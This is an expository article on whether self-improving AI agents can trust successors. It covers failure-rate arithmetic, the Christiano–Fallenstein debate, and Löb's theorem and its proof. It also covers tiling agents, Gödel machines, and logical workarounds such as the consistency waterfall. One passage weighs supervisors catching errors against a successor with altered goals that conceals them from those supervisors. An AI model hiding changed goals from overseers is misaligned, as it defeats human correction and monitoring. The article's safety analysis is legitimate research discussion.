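Tests cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in 100 billion. By the same arithmetic as for the thousand test inputs, 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 billion trials without a failure for every change. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which the successor will work. Fallenstein gives the example of a young AI considering a rewrite that must still give the intended results after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. No one can simulate those conditions without already having the resources of such an AI.

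If an agent proves each change correct, the total risk of error in its proofs is roughly the chance that the formal system or the proof checker is faulty, however many changes it makes. Yudkowsky gave the reasoning on a mailing list in 2005, in a passage that MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints. A proof is not certain, he wrote, because the formal system might be inconsistent. But if the system is consistent (strictly, it must also be sound), a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten steps, since the steps are not independent sources of failure. Likewise, if the system is sound and the proof checker works, a million proofs in that system are all correct.

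### How many changes, and how independent are the errors?

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later founded the Alignment Research Center, disputed most of these premises in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He considers talk of "billions" of changes misleading and puts the number in the tens at most. Ten improvements of 30 per cent multiply an AI's efficiency by more than 13, and by then its ability to design AI has grown so much that the earlier work is obsolete. The AI could also save up small improvements and install them together. If it always waited until they added up to 30 per cent, it would never run more than 23 per cent slower than it could have.

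If he is right, the reliability needed is far lower. With 50 changes, a one-in-5,000 risk of failure per change gives 99 per cent confidence in the whole sequence. About 15,000 trials of each change without a failure could support the one-in-5,000 estimate, if the trials were realistic.

Batching reduces the number of decisions but not the number of edits, so a batch of a million small edits could contain as many mistakes as a million separate ones. Christiano replies that each change to ordinary software also consists of many small features, and that although software often fails, its chance of failure is not overwhelming. He adds that the failures of related changes are highly correlated. If a million changes each carry a one-in-a-million risk and all fail together or not at all, the total risk is one in a million, compared with 63 per cent if they fail independently. If nobody knows how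 the errors are related, the only safe figure for the total risk is its upper limit, the number of changes multiplied by the risk of each. Fallenstein's one in 100 billion is enough on that basis, and she acknowledges that it is more than necessary.

Muehlhauser also raised with her an alternative from Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. Steinhardt had commented that he would approach the problem with a martingale before he tried mathematical logic. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. For example, a gambler's money is a martingale if he makes only fair bets. If he starts with £1 and can't go into debt, his chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 per cent, however long he plays. If an AI could fail only when some quantity of this kind reached a high level, its total risk would stay bounded over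 any number of rewrites.

Fallenstein accepted this as a more flexible version of her own calculation, one that lets an agent take slightly larger risks at some steps, but she maintained that most rewrites would still need extremely high confidence. Her reply is somewhat persuasive, because the bound holds only if the AI's risk behaves like the gambler's money. Someone would have to establish that about a successor whose actions nobody can foresee.

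The table also treats every error as permanent. Fallenstein herself says an AI could recover from a mistake in its image processing, though not from one in the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals. So the errors that matter are those that damage the goals or the checking code and then go unnoticed. Christiano thinks the greatest danger is a hidden error that leaves the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it optimises. He thinks such errors are much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Bugs are hardest to deal with when an adversary is searching for them, and AI design usually has no adversary. Older versions of a system can also watch the new version work.

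If supervisors caught all but one in 1,000 errors, a risk of one in a million per change would become one in a billion, and a million changes would carry a total risk of 0.1 per cent. But this estimate does not hold if the same fault causes the error and hides it from the supervisors, for example when a successor with altered goals conceals them. Christiano argues that deciding when to deceive takes calculation, which supervisors could monitor. He offers no measurements, and whether supervisors could do this presumably depends on how well they can understand the workings of a system more capable than themselves.

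Soares and Fallenstein also took errors seriously in MIRI's research agenda. They placed Vingean reflection under "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", with decision theory and logical uncertainty, and gave error-tolerant designs a separate section.

### Is proof reliable enough?

According to the fourth premise, proof is the only known way to reach the necessary confidence, so the argument works only if proofs are about that reliable. MIRI's own article on mathematical proofs gave examples from cryptography where they were not. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a very large number. Most people believe that this is too hard to do in practice, but nobody has proved it, and the system's security depends on it. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen would find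 the whole system much easier to break. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it did not cover this attack.

In another case, the proof itself was wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a new type of digital signature in 2007, with a proof of its security. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. The cause was an undetected error in the four-page proof. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues from mistakes like this that if proofs are the most reliable form of knowledge people have, and proofs sometimes fail, then there is a limit to how confident anyone can be of anything.

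Fallenstein asks for machine-checked proofs, which would prevent most errors of the second type. The Rabin type is harder to prevent, because a checker only confirms that a theorem follows from its axioms. A false axiom affects every proof that uses it, so the errors no longer multiply with the number of changes. However, nobody can show that the chance of a false axiom is below one in 100 billion, and a bad change that depends on one would pass every gate in the sequence. Each time an agent moves to different hardware or surroundings, it also needs new axioms to describe them, and any of these may be wrong.

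Fallenstein concedes that although a proof can show what a program would do on an ideal computer, a cosmic ray may still hit a transistor in a real one. She wants probabilistic reasoning and error-correcting techniques to deal with the difference, and she expects an AI to use logic for its own code and other methods for most of the outside world.

Muehlhauser remarked that formal verification, the use of machine-checked proofs to show that software meets a specification, scales badly because it takes so much computation and human labour. Fallenstein replied that a future AI could prove theorems about all its own parts. For image processing, it might prove only that the program always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it works correctly under assumptions that experience supports. She suspected that people find such proofs hard because their intuitions about why a program works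 are difficult to translate into logic. An AI designed from scratch could have intuitions that translate more easily.

Nothing available in 2013 could test that idea, but the tools have improved since. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and large language models makes it worth reconsidering how programs modify themselves. She proposes that every modification should carry a proof, so that properties of the whole system can be proved even though its code changes. This answers some of the doubt about how much work proofs take. MIRI's argument requires a more difficult proof, that an agent's goals will survive in successors that design their own successors.

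People change without proving anything, but this is weak evidence for or against demanding proof, because no mind has yet redesigned itself many times over. Muehlhauser asked Fallenstein what she would tell someone who felt that, given enough time to think, he could make many changes to himself and keep his values. She answered that he was probably wrong, and that anyone who did succeed would do it by proving theorems and having a computer check them. She said that humans have never changed their basic design, whereas a self-improving AI would probably change far more than the human brain has in five million years of evolution. Muehlhauser gave the example of his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, during which his brain kept using the same learning algorithm.

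### Does self-modification need a theory of its own?

Even if the numbers supported MIRI's argument, Christiano would object to treating self-improvement as a separate problem. He imagines an agent A that shares our values, expressed as a utility function U, and estimates uncertain quantities as well as we do. A is considering building B, which also maximises U. To decide, A has to estimate how good the world would be with B in it, which is another uncertain quantity. If A is a good estimator, it won't consistently overrate or underrate B, so it will give B the right weight in its decision.

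To the worry that A might be careless, Christiano answers that an agent with sound values and well-calibrated beliefs will strike the right balance between reliability and efficiency. He finds the opposite danger more plausible, that A might realise no design is safe enough and stop, while competitors race ahead and let their systems' values change. But he would leave this problem to A as well, because an AI that reasons at human level can also assess and build reliable systems at human level. His intuition is that people would not gain much by solving the problem in advance.

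Fallenstein, however, considers human-level judgement inadequate for a long series of rewrites. If the series is as long as she thinks, an agent like A should notice that it can't safely go on, and might well turn to proof. If there are only tens of important changes, careful engineering and supervision may be enough. The dispute therefore depends more on how many changes could do lasting damage than on logic. Fallenstein argues for starting early because there may not be enough time between understanding how general AI works and an intelligence explosion.

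Another argument for early work is that an AI might inherit its designers' mistakes about reasoning. If the designers left out a valid form of inference, the first AI might treat it as an error and build successors that rejected it too. Christiano doubts this, because a reasoner that wants to make correct predictions will come to accept any form of inference that produces them. He also points out that people have no axiom stating that they are trustworthy, and trust themselves only as far as experience has shown them to be reliable. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgements like those of wise peers, as evidence that new information can outweigh.

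On this view, sentences that refer to themselves cause less trouble. Let X be the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50 per cent probability". An agent that gives X 49 per cent and then learns this can sensibly change its mind and believe X, but the change makes X false unless the sentence refers to a fixed moment. Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy. He regards this as a general question about reasoning under uncertainty, and he doesn't expect techniques for approving successors to answer it.

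### What MIRI said the work was for

MIRI's Fallenstein called the agent that acts only on proofs a "toy model" and said that any practical AI would have to reason with probabilities. She hoped the results would lead to "insights that lead to insights" and eventually to a safe design. She expected a realistic system to have components that reason logically, or in some very similar way. Löb's theorem is one of several results that limit what a system can establish about itself. Another is Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Fallenstein thought simple ways of reasoning with probabilities would run into similar limits.

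Muehlhauser asked what precedent there was for work whose use lay so far in the future. He suggested, as an example, the early computer scientists who wanted a program to play chess at grandmaster level without knowing what such a program would look like. Fallenstein said her own work was probably more unusual because it was riskier, and she accepted that it might be the wrong approach.

Some of MIRI's other statements were much stronger. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that the only way he could see to build a Friendly AI was through self-modifications that were provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. In an October 2013 article, two months after the interview with Fallenstein, MIRI summed up its message on Friendly AI as "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work." In the same article, MIRI said that proof complements testing and offers more confidence than would otherwise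 be possible, but never certainty. It also suggested that an AI might need formal proofs only for its top layer of control. The arguments above do not justify the word "definitely", because they do not show that every combination of testing, supervision and correction would fail without proof.

In the abstract of its 2015 report, MIRI more cautiously said that work on proofs "may lead to insights" for more realistic approaches. A year later, in comments written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, MIRI wrote that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". It said it used logic because any general AI will face problems it lacks the capacity to settle by deduction, and must handle the resulting uncertainty. A theory of how to do so would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people can understand.

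## The Löbian obstacle: why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

An agent that acts only on proofs can hand over to a successor of the same kind if it can prove that the successor's proofs will lead to good actions. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out that a 1955 theorem by Martin Löb stands in the way of such a proof when both agents reason in the same formal system. They called this the Löbian obstacle. The theorem's short proof shows what the obstacle depends on.

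### Löb's theorem and its proof

Let T be a formal system that contains basic arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in its language. The formula □φ → φ means "if φ is provable in T, then φ", and it is one instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ.

In the example of the two even-number programs, the altered program returns an odd number for the input 1,000, so the claim that it always returns an even number is false. Anyone who relies on T will accept the sentence "if T proves that the altered program always returns an even number, then it does". But by Löb's theorem, T can prove this sentence only if it also proves the false claim. T can prove the matching sentence about the original program, but only because it can prove that the original program's output is always even.

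The proof of the theorem uses three facts about the provability operator:

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite list, and checking it is a calculation that T can reproduce.
- Distribution: T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Given a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ, one can join them and add χ as the last line.
- Axiom 4: T proves □φ → □□φ. T can itself carry out the reasoning behind necessitation.

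It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's numbering makes it possible to construct, for any φ, a sentence ψ for which T proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

The double arrow means that each side implies the other. In words, ψ amounts to "if this very sentence is provable, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T can then prove each of the following lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one half of the equivalence above.
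2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). Necessitation gives this from line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). Distribution gives this from line 2.
4. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ). This is another case of distribution.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). Lines 3 and 4 combine to give this.
6. □ψ → □□ψ. This is axiom 4.
7. □ψ → □φ. This follows from lines 5 and 6.
8. □ψ → φ. This follows from line 7 and the assumption □φ → φ.
9. ψ. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so the left-hand side follows.
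10. □ψ. Necessitation gives this from line 9.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ. The assumption comes in only at line 8, and three lines later T has proved φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. The same happens if T proves that there is any other statement it does not prove, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and so a system that fails to prove even one statement is consistent.

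None of this casts doubt on T. People who accept its axioms as true have good reason to think it consistent, and they can add "T is consistent" as an axiom. But the resulting system cannot prove its own consistency either.

The argument extends beyond proofs because the three facts about □ also hold in many logics where □ stands for what an agent knows or believes, as *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out. KD45, a common logic of belief, has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, written □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Once the language allows sentences like ψ, the eleven lines turn this axiom into a proof of 0 = 1. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about their own reasoning. Models that leave out self-referring sentences avoid the contradiction, but an agent that reasons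 about its own source code cannot easily leave them out.

### From the agent's rule to the soundness schema

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave their agent a simple rule. It takes an action b only after it has proved, in its own formal system, that b implies its goal G. Let the parent be the program that now controls the warehouse robot, and let G be "the robot never strikes a worker". The child is a replacement program with a faster planner, the same goal, the same rule and the same system T. Building the child is itself an action, so the parent must first prove that building it implies G. Suppose that only the child's actions could violate G. The natural proof goes like this:

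1. The parent reads the child's code and proves that, for every action b, the child takes b only if T proves b → G.
2. Suppose the child takes some action b. Then □(b → G) holds.
3. If b → G is provable, then it is true. So b → G.
4. The child has taken b, so G holds.
5. This works for every b, so building the child implies G.

Step 3 uses the soundness schema in the form □(b → G) → (b → G). The parent reasons in T, and by Löb's theorem T proves the instance for a given b only if it already proves b → G. The parent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action open to the child is safe, including driving at full speed into a worker. If it could prove that, the child's rule would be pointless and T would prove falsehoods.

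Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same gap in an agent that maximises expected utility. Their agent contains an untrusted "suggester" that proposes an action together with a proof that it is at least as good as a default action. If a checker rejects the proof, the agent takes the default. To approve a successor with the same design and proof system, such an agent would have to prove in T that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst of all possible policies.

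A single harmful action shows why the parent gets stuck. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that driving into a worker is safe. The child might find this proof and act on it. To rule that out, the parent would have to prove that T contains no proof that driving into a worker is safe, which amounts to proving that T is consistent. The parent could avoid having to prove consistency only by working out beforehand what the child will do, which the Vingean principle excludes.

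Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives examples in which no agent hands over control. In one, a machine M may act once it has established a sentence A₀, and it builds an assistant that searches for proofs in M's own system. The assistant reports that it has proved A₀. M knows that the report is accurate, but it has learned only that A₀ is provable, so it must fetch the proof and check it line by line before acting, even though it knows the check will succeed. In another, M has a short proof that a certain algorithm would produce a proof of A₀, but it can't act because the proof of A₀ would be too long for it ever to write down.

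A parent that stays in charge and checks each of its child's proofs therefore never faces the obstacle, which arises when the proofs are too long to check or when the child replaces the parent. In Amin's proposal, every modification must carry a proof, and a small proof checker outside the part of the system that changes permanently fills the parent's role. The checker's reliability depends on the people who built it. A checker's criteria can also change, but only if a checker one level up approves. Amin lists the logic of this repeated reflection as an open question.

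Weaver also shows why checking proofs one at a time doesn't give a proof about all of them. For any number g, a calculation settles whether g encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in M's system S. S can even prove that, for every g, S proves "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", because if g is not such a code, the calculation confirms it, and if it is, S is inconsistent and proves everything. But if S is consistent, it can't prove "no g encodes a proof of 0 = 1", because that is the statement that S is consistent. Similarly, a parent may be able to confirm the child's first, tenth and thousandth proofs, but before building the child it needs a statement about all of them.

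### A chain of weaker systems

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself. But a stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent, so a parent may be able to approve a child that reasons in a slightly weaker system than its own. Such systems can be arranged in levels. Level 0 is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and each higher level adds the axiom that the level below is consistent.

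| Level | Axioms beyond arithmetic | Child it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Levels 0, 1 and 2 are consistent | Level 2 |
| 2 | Levels 0 and 1 are consistent | Level 1 |
| 1 | Level 0 is consistent | Level 0 |
| 0 | None | None on the chain |

Give the robot's present program level 3 and its proposed successor level 2. The parent can't assume that everything level 2 proves is true, because its extra axiom only states that level 2 is consistent. For the goal "the robot never strikes a worker", that is enough, provided the model of the warehouse is one that a computer could simulate. The parent reasons as follows:

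1. Suppose the child takes action b, having proved at level 2 that b implies no strike ever happens.
2. Suppose a strike happens anyway, at some time t.
3. Simulating the warehouse up to time t is a finite calculation. Level 2 contains arithmetic, so it can reproduce the calculation and prove both that the child takes b and that a strike happens at t.
4. Level 2 then proves that no strike ever happens and also that one happens at t, which is a contradiction.
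5. Level 2 is consistent, by the parent's axiom. So there is no strike.

The parent's argument also covers grandchildren, because building one is among the actions b that the child may take, and step 1 applies to every such action. The level-2 child can approve a level-1 successor by the same reasoning, and that successor can approve one at level 0. The chain ends there, after three rewrites. The level-0 agent can still replace itself with a program that it can prove safe directly, or with one that reasons in a suitable fragment of arithmetic, but not with one that uses all of arithmetic.

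The argument works for any goal of the form "this never happens", because if such a goal fails, it fails at a definite moment and a calculation can confirm the failure. It also works for "the robot delivers the parcel by noon", since a calculation that runs until noon settles the matter. It doesn't work for "the robot delivers the parcel some day", because however long the parcel has been missing, it may still arrive later, so no finite calculation can contradict the claim. A consistent system can therefore prove such a claim even though it is false, and a parent with this goal needs to know more than that its child's system is consistent.

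Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain that also covers goals of this kind. Level 0 is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and each higher level adds the soundness schema for the level below. An agent at level 7 can approve one at level 6, so it can rewrite itself seven times. They found this solution unsatisfactory but thought it might lead to better ones.

How serious the limit is depends partly on the number of rewrites. If Christiano is right that there would be tens of important ones, a chain of 100 levels would be long enough. Even the billions that Fallenstein considers possible might be manageable, since a short program can list the axioms for a billion levels. But each successor reasons in a weaker system than its parent and can't return to a stronger one, although self-improvement should make an agent more capable. Under the rule that every action must provably achieve G, a trivial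 repair to the code also uses up a level, just as a complete redesign does. MIRI's researchers went on to look for sequences of systems that do not lose strength in this way.

### A case where agents with the same system succeed

Löb's theorem rules out a general proof that whatever the successor proves is true. Agents that share a proof system can still sometimes prove that their particular successors will do well. *A simple model of the loebstacle*, a short post, contains one example where they can and one where they cannot.

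The post describes an endless sequence of agents, numbered n = 0, 1, 2, …, which all reason in Peano arithmetic. Each agent can quit and receive 0, explode and receive −10, or continue and receive 2^(−n) plus the next agent's payoff. The best outcome is for every agent to continue, which is worth 2^(1−n) to agent n. Each agent goes through a list of claims of the form "this option is worth at least u" and takes the option in the first claim it proves.

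Suppose the next agent's list begins with the claim that exploding is worth at least −9.5. This is false, so the next agent will not find a proof of it and will not explode. But if arithmetic were inconsistent, the claim would have a proof, so arithmetic can't prove that the next agent won't explode. The present agent therefore can't prove that continuing is worth more than −9. Quitting provably brings 0, so the present agent quits if its own list includes a claim that quitting is worth at least some value between −9 and 0.

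Now suppose that every agent's list begins with a claim that continuing is worth some amount below 2^(1−n), and that arithmetic can prove this about the lists. Let P be the statement that every agent continues. If arithmetic proves P, it also proves the first claim on every list. Every agent then finds that proof and continues, so P is true. Arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it then proves P, so every agent continues. Löb's theorem justifies trust here, although it prevents it in the warehouse case. This success disappears if a claim about exploding comes before a correct claim about continuing. The post concludes that loops of this kind are not a robust foundation for trusting successors.

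### Does the Gödel machine meet the obstacle?

Schmidhuber's machine looks for a proof that a rewrite has higher utility than carrying on, rather than a proof that an action implies a goal. He thinks this may be easy to prove for a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher.

Doubling the speed of the proof searcher lets the machine find and act on more proofs, which helps only if acting on the extra proofs is good. Suppose the original searcher can get through a trillion proofs before the machine's life ends, and the faster one two trillion. Suppose too that the axioms A contain a contradiction, which first appears in proof number 1.5 trillion. Only the faster searcher reaches it, and the machine can then prove a target theorem for any rewrite, including one that erases its problem solver. People who trust A will dismiss this possibility, but the machine can't do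 so without proving that A is consistent, or at least that the next trillion proofs are harmless.

Fallenstein and Soares, researchers at MIRI, drew this conclusion in general terms. They treat a Gödel machine as an agent of their own design whose default action is to turn into another such agent, and they count doing nothing as turning into an identical one. The machine then lacks the soundness schema it needs to rewrite itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms. It could accept successors with weaker axioms, as in the chain, but they considered this undesirable.

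Well before MIRI raised this problem, Schmidhuber had argued that a proof of a target theorem already accounts for later rewrites, so all the "meta-levels" collapse into one. This is right about any proof the machine has found. If A is sound and proves that doubling the speed raises u, then doubling the speed does raise u, even after counting the effects of later rewrites. But the collapse doesn't make such proofs easier to find. The first proof now has to address whether later proofs are trustworthy, and the machine has only A to do this with.

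The Global Optimality Theorem assumes that A is sound. A reader outside the machine can grant this assumption because the axioms look correct. The proof searcher can use any theorem it has already proved, but it can't assume that its future theorems will be true. The Global Optimality Theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine has proved useful, so it can hold for a machine that never makes the rewrite its designer thinks is obvious.

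The programmer can't just add the missing assumption to A. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can use the same kind of self-reference that produces ψ to construct a system whose axioms include its own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, that system proves every statement, so a Gödel machine using it could justify any rewrite. Adding the weaker statement "A, as it stood before this addition, is consistent" is safe if A is sound. But the machine then reasons in the new system, and the axiom helps it trust only successors that use the old, weaker one.

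To prove that a rewrite is better than waiting, the machine also needs an upper limit on what waiting could bring. If A were inconsistent, the waiting machine might later accept any rewrite, and by luck this could be the best one possible. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than waiting. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which only asks that a rewrite be no worse, doesn't help much, because matching the best possible result is nearly as hard as beating it.

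Some rewrites avoid both problems. Schmidhuber describes a machine that begins with AIXI(t,l), Hutter's system with a very long set-up phase, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. A short proof can show that the machine should break off the set-up and start pressing. The proof can establish exactly what the machine will do after this rewrite, so it doesn't depend on trust in later proofs. It can also establish that waiting can't earn more than the maximum, while the set-up earns nothing. So the obstacle doesn't prevent a Gödel machine from rewriting itself, but it does affect rewrites after which the machine will go on acting on new proofs, and these are the ones that would make it a self-improving system over the long run.

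Even for those, MIRI's result shows only that one natural proof fails, not that no proof exists. In the post's lever-free example, the agents that all continue do establish something about successors with the same system, and a Gödel machine with a suitable searcher might do the same. But Schmidhuber does not write out the proof for the faster searcher, and the reasoning that makes it look easy relies on A being sound.

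### Finite machines

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that computability also limits self-improvement, because no program can be a universal certifier that correctly judges whether any proposed modification to any agent is an improvement. The argument uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which makes it possible to write programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. A standard example is a program that runs the certifier on itself and then does the opposite of what the certifier concluded. According to the paper, this limit can be avoided only by bounding evaluation and restricting the proposals to a finite set. A Gödel machine doesn't have to settle every case, but it still meets the Löbian obstacle with a successor that is almost a copy of itself.

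Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, uses a similar restriction to address the Löbian obstacle. He argues that the universe has a limited number of states, so any statement about a child agent and its surroundings belongs to a theory with a finite domain. Such a theory is consistent, and an agent with enough resources can decide every statement in it by checking all the cases. The agent therefore does not need Peano arithmetic to check whether its actions serve its goals. Hibbard accepts that a real agent may lack the resources to settle some questions, but he considers this a different problem from Gödel's.

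He is right that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to a finite domain where one can check every case. But a Gödel machine has no time to check everything its faster searcher might do, and a parent with n bits of memory can't list all 2^n states of a child with the same amount. The parent needs a short general argument, and the one at hand is that the child's proofs are sound. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so limiting the length of the child's proofs does not by itself let the parent use that argument.

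## Attempts to get round the obstacle within logic

### A chain with no lowest level

A parent that reasons in a stronger formal system can approve a child that reasons in a weaker one, but if the levels are built up from arithmetic, the chain ends after finitely many rewrites. Benja Fallenstein's 2013 note *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* described a chain that never ends.

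One way to build such a chain uses the statement that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove. Let C(n) stand for "no proof of a contradiction in ZFC has a code number of n or less". A finite calculation settles C(n) for any particular n. If ZFC is consistent, arithmetic therefore proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, but it never proves that C(n) holds for every n. System number n is then:

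Tₙ = Peano arithmetic + the axiom "if C(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

Each definition mentions the next system, which Gödel's numbering allows. Tₙ proves C(n) by calculation, and with its axiom it then proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, all these systems are sound, by a roundabout argument:

1. Add to ZFC the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged system is still consistent.
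2. The enlarged system proves that C(m) fails for some number m. The axiom of Tₘ then has a false condition, so Tₘ adds nothing to arithmetic and is consistent.
3. The axiom of the system just before Tₘ is therefore true, so that system is consistent too, and so on back to T₀. In this way the enlarged system proves the axiom of every Tₙ.
4. If some Tₙ contained a contradiction, so would the enlarged system. Every Tₙ is therefore consistent, and every axiom in the sequence is true.

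In the consistency waterfall, which Marcello Herreshoff contributed to the 2013 tiling draft, each agent reasons in one such system and its child reasons in the next. The parent approves the child by the same argument as on the finite chain, but this chain never ends, and every agent on it has at least full arithmetic.

Like the finite chain, the waterfall covers goals of the form "this never happens" but not "the robot delivers the parcel some day". Extending the axiom to everything the next system proves would make every system prove φ, the statement that ZFC is inconsistent, which as far as anyone knows is false. Each strengthened system proves "if the next system proves φ, then φ", because this follows from the new axiom when C(n) holds, and φ is true when C(n) fails. Now suppose arithmetic could prove that every system in the sequence proves φ. Each system could then prove that the next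 one proves φ, and so prove φ itself. This reasoning can be formalised in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem arithmetic proves that every system proves φ.

A robot built on such systems could hand the parcel to its successor, confident that the successor will act only in ways that get the parcel delivered. If every successor did the same, the parcel would never be delivered. MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

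The waterfall also requires the agents to leave open whether ZFC is consistent. If an agent accepts the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, all the systems in the sequence become equivalent, since arithmetic with this axiom proves all the others. The obstacle then returns because the parent and child reason in the same system. To keep approving successors, an agent would have to avoid a belief that most mathematicians hold.

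### Trust with a countdown

The tiling draft also contains a construction by Fallenstein called parametric polymorphism, in which parent and child use the same system. It adds to arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms leave undetermined. For every statement φ(κ), the system T_κ has the axiom:

If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So T_κ can infer a statement from the fact that T_κ proves it, but only after lowering κ by one in the statement. Induction shows that T_κ is sound whatever the value of κ. When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the axioms are trivially true. If the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is n, which makes the axioms true when κ is n + 1.

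The goal has to mention κ as well. Let it be "no strike in the next κ steps". The parent, acting at step t, wants to build a child that uses T_κ and starts at step t + 1:

1. The child takes an action only after T_κ has proved that the action leads to no strike in the κ steps from t + 1.
2. If κ is 0, the parent's goal covers no steps and there is nothing to show.
3. If κ is above 0, the trust axiom turns the child's theorem into the same statement about κ − 1 steps. So there is no strike in the κ − 1 steps from t + 1.
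4. The parent checks for itself that building the child causes no strike during step t. Together, these make κ steps without a strike.

The child can approve its own successor in the same way, with no loss of strength. Because the theorems hold for every value of κ, a person who trusts the arithmetic can set κ to a million or a billion and conclude that no strike ever happens. The agent can't conclude this, because T_κ cannot even prove that κ is above 0 without proving its own consistency. As far as the agent can tell, its successors may become unreliable when the countdown ends, and it goes ahead only because its goal doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

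Assuming that κ is large doesn't solve this. If a parent adds the axiom κ > 5, it can approve a child with the axiom κ > 4, but not one with κ > 5, because it trusts the child's conclusions only for κ − 1. The agents' theories still weaken with each generation, as they do on the finite chain.

A later variant replaced the number κ with an ordinal. Ordinals extend the whole numbers, and ω is the first ordinal after all of them. The proposer wanted an agent that could prove its chain of successors would go on forever, which required κ to be at least ω. For the agent to know that its child would know this too, κ had to be at least ω + 1, and for every later agent to know it, at least ω + ω. One critic objected that any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. The proposer answered that the ordinal in this design did not go down, but then found an error in the proof. Some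 ordinals, including ω, have no immediate predecessor, so κ − 1 may not exist. The proposer withdrew the ordinal version.

Ordinals can still be useful for stating goals. A countdown from ω must drop to some finite number at its first step, and the agent can choose that number then. Fallenstein worked on an extension of this kind, which can express goals such as "do this eventually, but you have a while before you must set a deadline". It cannot express a goal about a parcel that may arrive on any day, with no deadline. An agent with the general trust needed for such a goal can procrastinate.

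### Reflection in a proof assistant

All of these arguments were worked out on paper. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar carried out similar reasoning in HOL4, a program that checks every step of proofs written in higher-order logic. They implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", and avoided running into Löb's theorem by assuming that a large cardinal exists. A large cardinal is a set so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists.

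With this assumption, HOL4 can build a model of its own logic, a universe of sets in which all the logic's theorems are true. Fallenstein and Kumar made sure that φ means the same inside the model and outside it, so if φ is provable, it is true in the model and therefore true.

The trusting system is stronger than the one it trusts because it has the extra assumption, and repeating the step takes another assumption, as in the chain of levels. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore also described a version they called model polymorphism, intended for verifying systems that can replace themselves. It assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and leaves the size of the model undetermined, like κ.

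Their work shows that a computer can carry out and check reflection of this kind, so the difficulty is not that the arguments are too informal. But the work does not give an agent a way to trust its own assumptions. If no such cardinals exist, the theorems that depend on them guarantee nothing.

### Assertible rather than true

Weaver changed what an agent has to establish before it acts, using the philosophical notion of assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Writing ■φ for "φ is assertible", he accepts φ → ■φ, which he calls capture, because anyone with a justification for φ can recognise it as one. He leaves out the reverse, ■φ → φ, because it would guarantee that every assertible statement is true, including those whose justifications rely on this principle. His logic also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is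 either true or false.

This allows self-reference without a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by capture L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is refuted, and by capture "not L" is assertible. The argument goes no further, because the assertibility of "not L" does not imply that L is not assertible.

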